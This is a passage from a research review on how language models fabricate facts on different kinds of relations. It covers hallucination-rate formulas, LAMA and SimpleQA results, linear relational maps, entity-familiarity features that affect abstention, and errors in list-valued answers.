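The last two rows could both be called the "hallucination rate", but they rank the relations in opposite orders. Bang and colleagues use the first, which is 100% minus answered-case accuracy. Jackson and colleagues use the second but also include partly correct answers in the denominator. A reader who compares published hallucination rates without checking the formulas could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which relation needs attention.

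Combining the results into one score doesn't help measure guessing. Jackson and colleagues' main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Countries score 65 and fathers score 10, even though there is far more guessing about countries.

The last of the four rates in the table is closest to the fabrication rate. The two are equal if every wrong answer and every abstention occurs because the model lacks the fact. That condition holds by design for invented subjects but is rarely certain for real ones, since some wrong answers come from faulty memory and a cautious model may decline a question it could have answered.

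Real subjects also leave fewer replies to analyze. The 75% for countries is based on only 20 replies, so its margin of error is about 19 percentage points. With 200 invented subjects, as in Lu and colleagues' test, the margin is at most about 7 points.

### What a breakdown by cardinality can hide

Averaging the relations' rates within each cardinality class can be misleading, as an early example shows. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called LAMA. They turned triples into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted how often a model's first choice for the blank was right. The table gives their results for BERT-large, the best model they tried, on 41 Wikidata relations. The last column shows the score from always guessing the relation's most common object.

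| Class | Relations | Facts | BERT-large | Commonest object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% |

BERT's accuracy drops steadily as subjects and objects have more partners, but its 74.5% on one-to-one relations comes from only two relations. These are almost certainly "capital of" and "has capital", which are both among the 41 and express the same facts in opposite directions. If so, the 74.5% measures how well BERT knew capital cities, which are among the facts encyclopedias mention most often, and it can't support a general claim about one-to-one relations.

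The last column shows that BERT beat the constant guess by only about 2 points on many-to-many relations and about 10 on many-to-one relations. Much of its apparent knowledge in those two classes could therefore come from default answers. On capitals, a constant guess is almost useless because nearly every country has a different one. The three classes differ in how concentrated their answers are on a few objects as well as in cardinality, so a table of accuracy by cardinality can't separate the effects of the two.

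Relations within one class can also differ more than the classes do. In a separate part of LAMA, BERT-large correctly predicted 16.1% of birthplaces, 14.0% of places of death and 1.4% of birth dates. All three relations are many-to-one, but their scores are far below the 34.2% average for that class.

Even the ranking of individual relations depends on the choice of subjects. LAMA included only subjects with a Wikipedia page and only objects that BERT could write as a single token. Veseli and colleagues compared it with their own random sample of Wikidata, which had neither restriction. They discarded BERT's least confident answers until 90% of the rest were correct, then measured the share of facts it still recovered. For the makers of products, BERT recovered 86% on LAMA and 3% on the random sample. For native languages, it recovered 68% and 61%, so the ranking of the two relations reversed.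 Part of the drop came from answers too long for BERT to produce, a limit that modern models don't have, but the more obscure subjects probably contributed too.

A tester should therefore report each relation separately, next to its profile, and treat relations as the units of comparison. The 13,096 many-to-many facts in LAMA come from 16 relations, so they count as 16 observations about many-to-many relations. To compare the classes fairly, the tester should also control for how often the facts appear in training text.

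### Faults in the questions and reference answers

Correct answers that are missing from the database distort tests of language models too, and more so on some relations than others. Veseli and colleagues had improved versions of BERT fill in blanks in Wikidata, kept the answers above a confidence threshold, and asked people to check 50 for each relation. The checkers judged 90% of the citizenships and 82% of the native languages to be true or plausible, but only 22% of the product makers. If a grader treated every blank as proof that no answer existed, it would wrongly condemn most of the citizenships and few of the product makers. (The true shares may be somewhat lower, since more than a third of the citizenships were merely plausible, without direct evidence.)

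Conflicting sources cause similar trouble. At one stage of their revision, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%), mostly because the wording was ambiguous or the sources disagreed about the answer.

Questions about facts that change need a date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers never change or that name a year, such as who was US president in 1995. The original SimpleQA likewise required answers that do not change, according to *HalluLens*. For a relation such as "chief executive of", a tester should add the date to every question, including those about invented companies. Otherwise the questions about real and invented companies will differ in wording as well as in subject.

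Many tests leave out questions with several correct answers, which is the most serious gap for a study of relation structure. Joo and colleagues kept only facts with a single answer because, when several answers are valid, a tester can't distinguish a model that lacks the listed fact from one that prefers another valid answer. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how teaching a model new facts damages old ones. Its dataset of 432,562 facts covers 39 relation types but excludes relations with several equally valid objects.

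These choices make grading reliable, but they remove much of the data needed to compare cardinality classes. Filtering individual facts, as Joo and colleagues did, can also distort the relations that remain. For example, "parent of" would include only people with one recorded child, who may be less famous or less well documented than people with several.

A test with invented subjects can include one-to-many and many-to-many relations without a reference answer for each question. For example, any names a model gives for the children of an invented woman are fabrications, so checking them does not require a complete list.

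Selecting questions for difficulty can also bias the comparison. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong, and they later dropped questions that every leading model got right. This filtering keeps a benchmark useful as models improve. But if it removes most of the questions about birthplaces and few of those about fathers, the remaining birthplace questions will be unusually hard, and the relation will look more prone to fabrication than it is.

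### What current benchmarks report

Leading benchmarks now measure abstention, but they mostly group results by something other than the relation. Bang and colleagues group answerable questions by how central the subject's page is in Wikipedia's link network, and questions about nonexistent things by how they invented the names.

Jackson and colleagues report results for six domains in *AA-Omniscience*. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Each domain mixes many relations. Their legal examples include a question about which county a disputed farm was in and another about the name of a case. Jackson and colleagues have released 600 of the 6,000 questions. A tester could re-sort those 600 by relation,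 but Jackson and colleagues warn that the set is too small for reliable results even by domain.

*SimpleQA Verified* comes closest, because Haas and colleagues label each of its 1,000 questions by topic and by type of answer, such as date, number, person or place. They balanced the answer types because 32.8% of the original questions asked for a date and 24.1% for a person, which could penalise a model with one weakness. Their results table gives only overall scores, but the questions and labels are public, so anyone with a model's replies can calculate its rates for each type of answer.

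A type of answer still covers many relations. Dates of birth and dates of foundation are both dates, but a model may invent one far more often than the other. To measure how often a model fabricates on a single relation, a tester needs a hundred or more questions about it. The original SimpleQA had that many for one relation, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but Haas and colleagues removed such near-duplicates to keep one narrow topic from distorting the overall score.

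## Relations with few possible answers and the role of linearity

Lu and colleagues propose that language models fabricate more often on relations like "located in country" because one simple calculation inside the model can produce an answer for any subject. Even with no information about Tedoso Hall, a model can give a plausible answer about its location by naming any large country, whereas saying who runs Dalete Systems requires coming up with a person's name. Lu and colleagues invented both the hall and the company for SyntHal, their test of 15 relations.

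### How one map could answer for any subject

A language model turns each name it reads into a vector, which its layers then transform step by step. In 2024, Evan Hernandez and others found that for some relations a single affine map approximates the result of all these steps. The map has the form ô = Ws + b, where s is the subject's vector, ô is the predicted vector of the object, and the matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject of the relation.

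Such a map returns a vector for any input, including the vector for Tedoso Hall. If all its results lie close to the names of countries, the answer will be a country. A missing fact doesn't stop the calculation or mark the result as unreliable. TransE has the same property, which is why even its wrong answers for Lil Wayne's birthplace were places.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model has no such map for "chief executive of", so abstaining should be easier when it has stored nothing about the company.

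The map also suggests where default answers could come from. If invented names carry little information, Ws will be similar for all of them, and the model may place many unknown landmarks in the same country. Training on ordinary text favors such guesses, because a sentence that begins "Tedoso Hall is a building in" nearly always goes on to name a place, and a model will be right more often if it predicts a common country than a rare one.

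### Measuring linearity

Lu and colleagues measured linearity separately for each relation and model, using real triples that Hernandez's team had collected:

1. They set aside 25% of the triples for testing and used the rest for fitting.
2. They ran each triple through the model as text. They recorded the subject's vector halfway through the layers and the object's vector near the last layer.
3. They found the W and b that best turned subject vectors into object vectors in the fitting set.
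4. They applied this map to the test subjects and compared the results with the true object vectors.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The linearity score is the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o) over the test triples, where o is the true object vector. For example, if a star's vector has a cosine of 0.03 with its constellation's vector, and the map's output has a cosine of 0.95 with it, that star contributes 0.92 to the average.

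Each vector contains thousands of numbers, and no relation has that many triples for fitting, so many maps would fit the data perfectly. Lu and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large numbers in W. The penalty made the maps more accurate on the test triples.

The table shows some of their examples, all of them wrong or unsupported answers.

| Relation | Linearity | Subject | Model's answer |
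|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's country | 0.94 | Tedoso Hall (invented) | United States |
| Star's constellation | 0.92 | Bolo-03459 (invented) | Scorpius |
| Product's maker | 0.92 | iISO flash shoe (real) | Nike |
| Person's father | 0.69 | Yehudi Menuhin (real) | Salomon Menuhin |
| Company's chief executive | 0.62 | Dalete Systems (invented) | Golan Vekstein |

The model seems to have guessed Nike from the word "shoe", but the iISO flash shoe is a camera fitting. Nike is still a real company that makes products, whereas the names "Salomon Menuhin" and "Golan Vekstein" don't refer to anyone in particular.

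A map can score high while making little use of the subject. Suppose the vectors of all 88 constellations point in nearly the same direction. A map with W set to zero and b set to the average of those vectors would return the same vector for every star, yet it would come close to every constellation and show a large gain in cosine.

Another check by Lu and colleagues partly answers this concern. They fitted similar maps whose results can be decoded into text, and tested them on questions the models got right. Averaged over 28 relations, the maps' first token (a word or part of one) matched the model's 53% to 56% of the time, a rate called faithfulness. Always giving the relation's most common token would have matched about 20% of the time. The relations ranked in much the same order by faithfulness as by the cosine score, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90.

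### Results on invented and real subjects

The four main models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their overall fabrication rates ranged from 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B to 87.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Within each model, the rate tended to be higher on more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma-7B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B. Linearity accounts for 34% to 70% of the variation in fabrication rates across relations, based on the squared correlations.

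With only 15 relations, these correlations are imprecise. When Lu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the relations, the 95% range for Gemma's correlation ran from 0.19 to 0.95. But no single relation produces the result, because the correlations stayed above 0.5 whichever one they left out. Gemma's rose to 0.80 without the superhero-archnemesis relation, which evidently did not fit the pattern.

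The pattern also appeared in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. The 123-billion model still fabricated in 68% of its replies, so size alone was not enough to make it abstain. Instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to matter more. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated 66.5% of the time without it and 20.5% with it.

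All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Outsiders can't measure linearity in the leading closed models of 2026 because they have no access to the internal vectors, though they can measure fabrication rates for each relation.

The grading rule may also raise the rates slightly, because Lu and colleagues told the grader to count any specific guess as a hallucination, even a hedged one such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John".

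When the models gave a specific answer about a real subject, they were more often right if the relation was linear. A relation can therefore have both a high fabrication rate and high accuracy on the real subjects for which the models give a specific answer. Lu and colleagues speculate that models learn the facts of a linear relation from fewer examples.

Lu and colleagues then examined 13,960 answers about real subjects that did not match the reference answer. Of these, 80.9% were of the right type, such as a real country when the question asked for one. Answers of the wrong type included a Condé Nast vice-presidency given as an athlete's playing position. The share of right-type answers was higher on more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

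The grading rule explains part of this pattern. A father had to be a publicly known person to count as the right type, so "Salomon Menuhin" did not qualify. A model can easily invent a father but is unlikely to invent a country. Relations with a short, fixed list of answers would therefore score higher even if linearity had no effect.

### Linearity or a short list of answers

The same problem affects the main result, because linear relations such as a landmark's country also tend to have few possible answers. Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with regressions on the fabrication rates for 60 combinations of model and relation. Each regression allowed for differences between models and included a measure of the answer space calculated from the real triples. They then added linearity to see whether it improved the prediction.

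| Measure of the answer space | Variation explained without linearity | Variation explained with linearity | p-value for linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | 51.6% | 64.6% | 0.00001 |
| Entropy as a share of its maximum | 51.6% | 64.6% | 0.000001 |
| Log of the number of different answers | 58.3% | 64.6% | 0.02 |
| Log of the effective number of answers | 61.4% | 64.6% | 0.09 |

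Adding linearity improves prediction a lot when the other predictor is the share of the most common answer, but only a little when it is the effective number of answers. In the last row, its contribution is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Linearity may still have an effect, but 15 relations are too few to reliably separate two properties that so often occur together.

The evidence for linearity is probably somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest. The regressions treat the 60 rates as independent, but the rates come from only 15 relations, and if one model often fabricates on a relation, the others are likely to as well. A single fixed shift also predicts fabrication nearly as well as a full matrix. When Lu and colleagues replaced Ws + b with s + d, where d is the average difference between object and subject vectors, the correlations with fabrication were 0.57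 to 0.81. This is TransE's formula, with one vector for the whole relation. Fabrication may therefore depend on the answers lying close together, which is more likely when there are few of them.

The type of subject is another possible explanation. SyntHal's relations cover people, landmarks, companies, superheroes, products and stars, and a model may decline questions about an unknown person more often than questions about an unknown building. Ferrando and colleagues left basketball players out of one analysis because a small Gemma model declined almost every question about them. Lu and colleagues controlled for the length of the invented names and for how real or fictional they looked, and the association with linearity remained. A stricter test would compare only the seven relations about people, which include father and mother as well as sport and instrument.

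Results from a different kind of question support the idea that the range of possible answers matters, but complicate the idea that fewer possible answers mean more fabrication. Jung and Gonen found that models invented dates and places for made-up things less often than they invented word origins or uses. They suggest that questions about word origins and uses have more plausible answers.

The prompt had a much larger effect than any property of the relation did. Lu and colleagues repeated SyntHal first with no instruction, and then with an instruction to reply "I don't know" unless the model knew the answer.

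| Model | Fabrication rate: short answer requested | Correlation with linearity | Fabrication rate: no instruction | Correlation with linearity | Fabrication rate: "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | Too few cases | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0.66 | 0% |

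Prompts that invited the models to say "I don't know" removed nearly all fabrications. Only Mistral still made enough of them to compare relations, and its correlation fell to 0.32, which is not statistically significant. The models could evidently respond to the names being unfamiliar, but whether they did depended on the instruction. Relation structure therefore matters most when a prompt asks for a short answer and doesn't mention abstaining, as prompts in many real applications do.

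This doesn't mean that one extra sentence in the prompt solves the problem, because questions about invented subjects can't show whether a model abstains too much.

Finally, the evidence is correlational. Lu and colleagues fitted the maps on real subjects and compared them with overall fabrication rates on invented subjects. They did not put the vector for Tedoso Hall through the fitted map to see whether it returned "United States". Even if it did, the model might reach that answer in another way. To show that the map causes the fabrication, researchers would have to alter the model's relevant vectors and see whether it abstained.

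### What makes a relation linear

Linearity may depend less on the relation than the term "linear relational decodability" suggests. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that they could largely predict linearity from what a model associates with the subject before anyone asks a question. They worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and measured linearity by how often a relation's linear map gave the same first token as the model.

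The researchers' tool, the entity lens, uses a neutral prompt such as "Russia is known for". They calculated how small changes in a subject's vector would change the model's next token, and averaged the results over several subjects of the same type. Applying the average to a new subject ranks every token the model could give. For Russia, they would expect "vodka" and "Kremlin" to rank high.

Rohweder and colleagues then checked how high the lens ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as what Russia's capital is. They gave the lens no information about the relation, but across 28 relations its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. They conclude that a relation tends to be linear when its answers are among the things its subjects are known for.

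To check this without the lens, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the right object appeared. The table combines these results with the average number of subjects that share an object.

| Relation | Subjects per object | Map matches model | Object appears in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 92% | Not measured |
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 95% | 69% |
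| Star's constellation | 11.7 | 47% | 48% |
| Landmark's country | 9.2 | 80% | 56% |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 88% | 29% |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 7% | 11% |
| Person's mother | 1.0 | 7% | 10% |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 5% | Not measured |

The number of subjects per object explains the lens's worst predictions. Maps for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark were more faithful than the lens predicted. No name is chiefly known for its gender, but the gender map has only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives were less faithful than predicted, because each answer belongs to about one subject and there are hundreds of possible answers.

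Universities were another exception, because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, and the map could match that token without identifying any particular university.

The dataset's size also affects the answer-space measures in Lu and colleagues' regressions, which use the same triples. Thousands of universities exist, but the dataset contains only 69, compared with hundreds of different fathers, so some relations look more restricted than they are. Controlling for a poorly measured variable usually removes too little of its effect, so part of the effect attributed to linearity may still come from the answer space.

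Lu and colleagues' example gives constellations a cosine score of 0.92, nearly as high as the score for landmarks' countries, but in OLMo the map matched the model only 47% of the time. The difference could come from the models or the fitting methods. We would also expect it if a map reliably returned something close to a constellation without identifying the right one, which would be enough for fabrication.

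Rohweder and colleagues also tested the two parts that each map adds together, a constant part that is the same for all subjects and a part that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals produced the correct capital for 12. When they replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities, it still produced the correct capital for 12. The constant part therefore determines which relation the map computes, while the subject part supplies information about the country.

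The constant part alone produced none of the 22 capitals. But it gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right playing position for 7, even though it contained no information about the individual athlete. So when a relation has few possible answers, the constant part can act as a default answer. Something similar may happen when a model is given the name of an invented athlete, since it has no stored facts about that athlete.

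Rohweder and colleagues did not measure fabrication, but their findings make it harder to explain fabrication by linearity. If a relation is linear mainly because real subjects evoke their answers, it isn't obvious why linearity should predict fabrication about invented subjects, which have no true answers to evoke. The set of possible answers is a more direct explanation because it is the same for real and invented subjects.

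A relation that is linear but has many possible answers could help decide between the two explanations. One candidate, which SyntHal doesn't include, is which band a singer leads. In OLMo, the linear map for this relation matched the model 86% of the time, on fewer than ten test subjects, even though each singer leads a different band. If linearity drives fabrication, models should readily invent a band for a made-up singer. If having few possible answers drives it, they should abstain more, as they tend to with chief executives.

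### How familiarity with a name affects abstention

To fabricate a fact, a model has to produce a candidate answer and give it instead of abstaining. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, which mark names as known or unknown, affect both steps.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The same features worked for all four types. One responded to "Michael Jordan", for example, and another to "Michael Joordan".

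When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads carry information from the name to the place where the answer will appear. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name, even if the person was famous. When the researchers removed the model's ability to produce that feature, the model abstained much less often. The feature therefore seems both to reduce recall and to make the model more likely to abstain.

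Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the two tendencies competing. When researchers gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, features related to sport pushed it toward naming one, but stronger "can't answer" features led it to decline. For Michael Jordan, known-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

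This competition could explain why fabrication rates differ between relations even when every subject is unknown. An unfamiliar name may activate the "can't answer" features about equally for every question. But a question about a sport or a continent could favor answering more strongly than a question about a father, because a few answers are likely whatever the name. Neither research team tested this across relations.

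The mechanism is less useful when a model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues label each subject as a whole, so a feature that tracks their labels can't distinguish Menuhin's instrument, which the model can probably recall, from his father's name. Anthropic's researchers saw this error when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy had not written. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it declined. Suppressing the known-name features eventually made it decline for Karpathy too.

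Models also have some information about whether they will answer an individual question correctly. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and that also responded to text about undisclosed or unknown information. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is useful, but much weaker than the separation between known and unknown names.

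A developer could use familiarity directly by making a model abstain whenever it doesn't recognize the subject. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that the model would then abstain more on little-known subjects, so people who ask about them would get fewer answers. Anyone able to alter the model's internal activity could also suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

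### Fabrications built on familiar associations

A model can also give a wrong answer because a name is familiar. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", which can lead a model to say he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that, inside a model, such errors look much like correct recall.

Researchers gave two open models 12,293 incomplete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called the error associated, meaning that it depended strongly on the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated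 errors.

Associated errors were mostly about well-known people. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors about well-known people were associated.

Information from the name mattered more for associated errors, as expected, because Cheang and colleagues had sorted the errors by how much they depended on the name. But measurements not used for the sorting also distinguished the two kinds of error. At the point where the model produces its answer, the internal vectors for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. The model also spread its predictions over many possible names before an unassociated error, but concentrated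 them on a few before an associated error or a correct answer.

This makes associated errors hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on Llama, which used internal vectors, the probability of the answer, or the popularity of the subject. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 for associated errors.

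Training models to abstain ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the share of new associated-error questions it declined only to 33%.

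A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may well have the right answer stored, so not every associated error is a fabrication. Cheang and colleagues took only one answer to each question, so their counts can't separate fabrications from failures to recall a stored answer.

Cheang and colleagues' choice of relations also limits what their results show about relation structure. They used father, mother, spouse and birth date, which all have many possible answers, and deliberately left out relations such as citizenship because models can often predict a person's citizenship from the name. On relations with few possible answers, a model may mostly predict one or two default answers even when it has learned nothing about the subject. Detectors that rely on the probability of the answer could then miss unassociated fabrications as well.

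## Relations with several correct answers or none

A model can add false answers or leave out true ones when a question has several correct answers, and it can make up an answer when there is none. In *Can LMs Store and Retrieve 1-to-N Relational Knowledge?*, Nagasawa, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) saw the first two errors when they asked T5, a small model from Google, about parents and children. T5 correctly listed Alan Alda's three daughters but added a fourth, "Nanna Alda", and it named only two of Jeb Bush's three children. Naming a husband for Jane Austen, who never married, would be an example of the third error.

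When a question has several correct answers, leaving one out isn't a fabrication, although a reader may take the list to be complete. Adding a name with no basis is a fabrication even when the rest of the list is right. When asked for Jane Austen's spouse, the right reply is that she never married, which is different from abstaining.

Most researchers score lists by precision, the share of listed items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model listed. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) gives the example of the actor Natalie Portman, whose languages in the reference data are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers English, Spanish, French and Italian has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. A model that listed all five languages along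 with five false ones would also score 0.67, so F1 alone doesn't show how much a model leaves out correct items or adds false ones.

### How a model writes a list

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies how two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For example, a model that has written "Beijing" and "Shanghai" then has to add a third Chinese city.

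1. In the middle layers, attention heads copy information about the subject, China, to the position where the next word will appear.
2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use this information to raise the scores of all three answers, including the two already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads look back at "Beijing" and "Shanghai" and lower their scores. The feed-forward layers lower them further.
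4. In the last layers, the scores rise again, especially for answers not yet on the list. The model writes the highest-scoring one, Guangzhou.

Yan and Jia tested which words this process depends on by adding noise to the model's vectors for the country's name, then restoring individual parts of the calculation to their original values. Restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the model's answer by about 0.55. Adding noise to the earlier answers gave a similar result. The earlier answers trigger their own suppression and also help raise the scores of later answers.

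Yan and Jia examined only lists in which all three answers were correct. Llama managed this for 73% of countries but only 13% of artists and 15% of actors. Their experiments therefore don't show how false items get onto a list, but the mechanism suggests some possibilities:

- The model may promote a false candidate along with the true ones. A film by an actor's frequent co-star could score highly because the two names often appear together.
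- The model may run out of true candidates. If it knows two of an actor's films and the prompt asks for three, it suppresses the two it has given, and some other title then has the highest score, however low that score is.
- One false item may lead to another, since earlier answers help to promote later ones.
- The model may stop at the wrong point. Yan and Jia's prompts asked for exactly three items, but a model that has to decide for itself when a list is complete may stop late and add false items, or stop early and omit true ones.

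A tester could look for the second cause by recording where each false item appears in its list. If models produce false items because they have run out of true ones, false items should be more common near the end of a list and start earlier for subjects the model has learned less about. In two of T5's lists, the false name came last. "Nanna Alda" followed three real daughters, and "Leo Peres" followed two of the three children of Shimon Peres, the Israeli statesman. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

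### Knowing the items and listing them

A model may have learned every item and still fail to list them. Nagasawa and colleagues showed this with T5 and BART, two models from 2019 that are tiny by current standards. They trained the models on 3,000 parents at a time, with one child per sentence, as in "Tom has a child named Emma". When they had the models produce as many names as each parent had children, the models recalled nearly 90% of the children.

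They also trained the models to give complete lists of children for some of the parents, then tested them on 600 other parents, whose children the models had learned one by one but never as a list. The table shows the results for BART.

| Children per parent | Completely correct lists | Lists with a false name | Lists with a name missing | Lists with a repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 49.3% | 280 | 0 | 18 |
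| Three | 9.7% | 229 | 306 | 7 |
| Four | 2.2% | 175 | 406 | 6 |

The main error was false names for parents with two children and omissions for parents with four. Part of the difficulty was that the model had to determine how many names to give, whereas the researchers had fixed the number in the earlier test.

Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, found another cause of omissions in newer models. They asked models for 37 well-known lists, from the planets to the popes, that people usually write in a particular order, such as alphabetical or chronological. In some runs, they supplied the first few items and had the model continue. The table gives F1 scores for Google's Gemma-3-12B.

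| Items supplied at the start | Lists of under 15 items | Lists of 15 to 50 | Lists of over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 89.7% | 80.9% |
| The usual first item | 92.2% | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| One random item | 90.1% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| Several items in random order | 84.7% | 73.9% | 48.2% |

Supplying several items in random order reduced performance the most, especially on long lists. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma was also affected, and its F1 on long lists fell from 85.1% to 57.5%. In one example, Gemma-3-12B could normally name all 16 German states, but it tended to omit Bremen when it had to continue a list that began with nine others in random order.

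The model's internal activity suggests why. In Gemma-3-12B, the planets rose toward the top of the ranking of possible next words from about layer 20 of 48, and later layers sorted them into their usual order. Across 12 lists, this sorting was weaker when the list began with an item from the middle or the end. Schrader and colleagues also found that some Formula 1 world champions the model left out had ranked high as possible next words early in the list but never came first. An omission is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Someone who already knows part of a list is better off asking for all of it and then merging the two.

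These lists are unusually easy for a language model because encyclopedias print them in full, whereas a minor actor's films may never be listed together. Schrader and colleagues also required nearly exact spelling, so a variant of a name could count as both a false item and an omission.

Another 2026 test, *Blind Men and the Elephant*, covers little-known facts that have more than one verified account. A reply is complete if it gives every account, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or includes anything false. Dividing the number of complete replies by the total of complete and partial replies measures omissions separately from false items. With 40 complete, 20 partial and 40 failed replies, the result is 67%.

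### Obscure subjects and false items

Models do much worse on lists about obscure subjects. *KAMEL* contains 200 test questions for each of 234 Wikidata relations, with up to ten correct answers per question. The best model that Kalo and Fichtel tried in 2022, Meta's OPT-13b, had an average F1 of 17.6%. Its scores were close to that average on questions with one correct answer, but just above 5% on those with two and between 1% and 5% on those with more. The prompts probably contributed to this drop, because they began with examples from the same relation, and most of those examples had a single answer.

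Across relations, F1 ranged from 0% to 93%, and the number of correct answers doesn't explain the range. Breeds of animal scored 93%, because most of the animals were racehorses and all of those were Thoroughbreds. The languages a person speaks, which often have several correct answers, scored 56%. Dates of birth, which have only one, scored 0%. A small set of possible answers seems to have helped more than having just one correct answer.

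Accuracy also depends on the choice of subjects. OPT-13b scored 0% when asked which places share a border, mostly because the questions were about small municipalities. A 2026 system with a larger model, tested only on countries, scored 95%.

LM-KBC, a yearly contest in building databases from language models, shows how many false items a long list can contain. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports results for five teams, all using the same small model, Qwen3-8B, without outside sources. One task was to name everyone who had won a given award. The team with the best overall score averaged 5% precision and 19% recall on this task, so on average about 19 of every 20 names it listed for an award were wrong. Another team had 16% precision but only 4% recall. The test included only ten awards, so these averages are rough.

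When a question has many correct answers, one remedy is to have the model check each item in its answer with a separate question that has only one. In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and others at Meta tested this with a method called Chain-of-Verification. The model first drafts a list, for example of politicians born in New York. It then writes and answers a question about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and uses the answers to revise the list.

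On 56 questions of this kind, Llama 65B originally gave an average of 0.59 correct names and 2.95 false ones per question. The best version of the method reduced these to 0.38 and 0.68, which raised the share of names that were correct from 17% to 36%. Yet the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly, which suggests that many of the false names in its original lists contradicted facts it could recall if asked from the other direction. The model is now old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a current one.

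Having a model check its own answers also removes some correct ones. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) turned each answer from OpenAI's GPT-3 into a statement such as "Niger neighbours Libya" and asked the model whether it was true. About 61% of the answers this removed were wrong, and the rest were right. On the final test, the check raised precision from 78.2% to 79.8% but lowered recall from 70.1% to 69.0%, and F1 hardly changed.

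### When the correct answer is nothing

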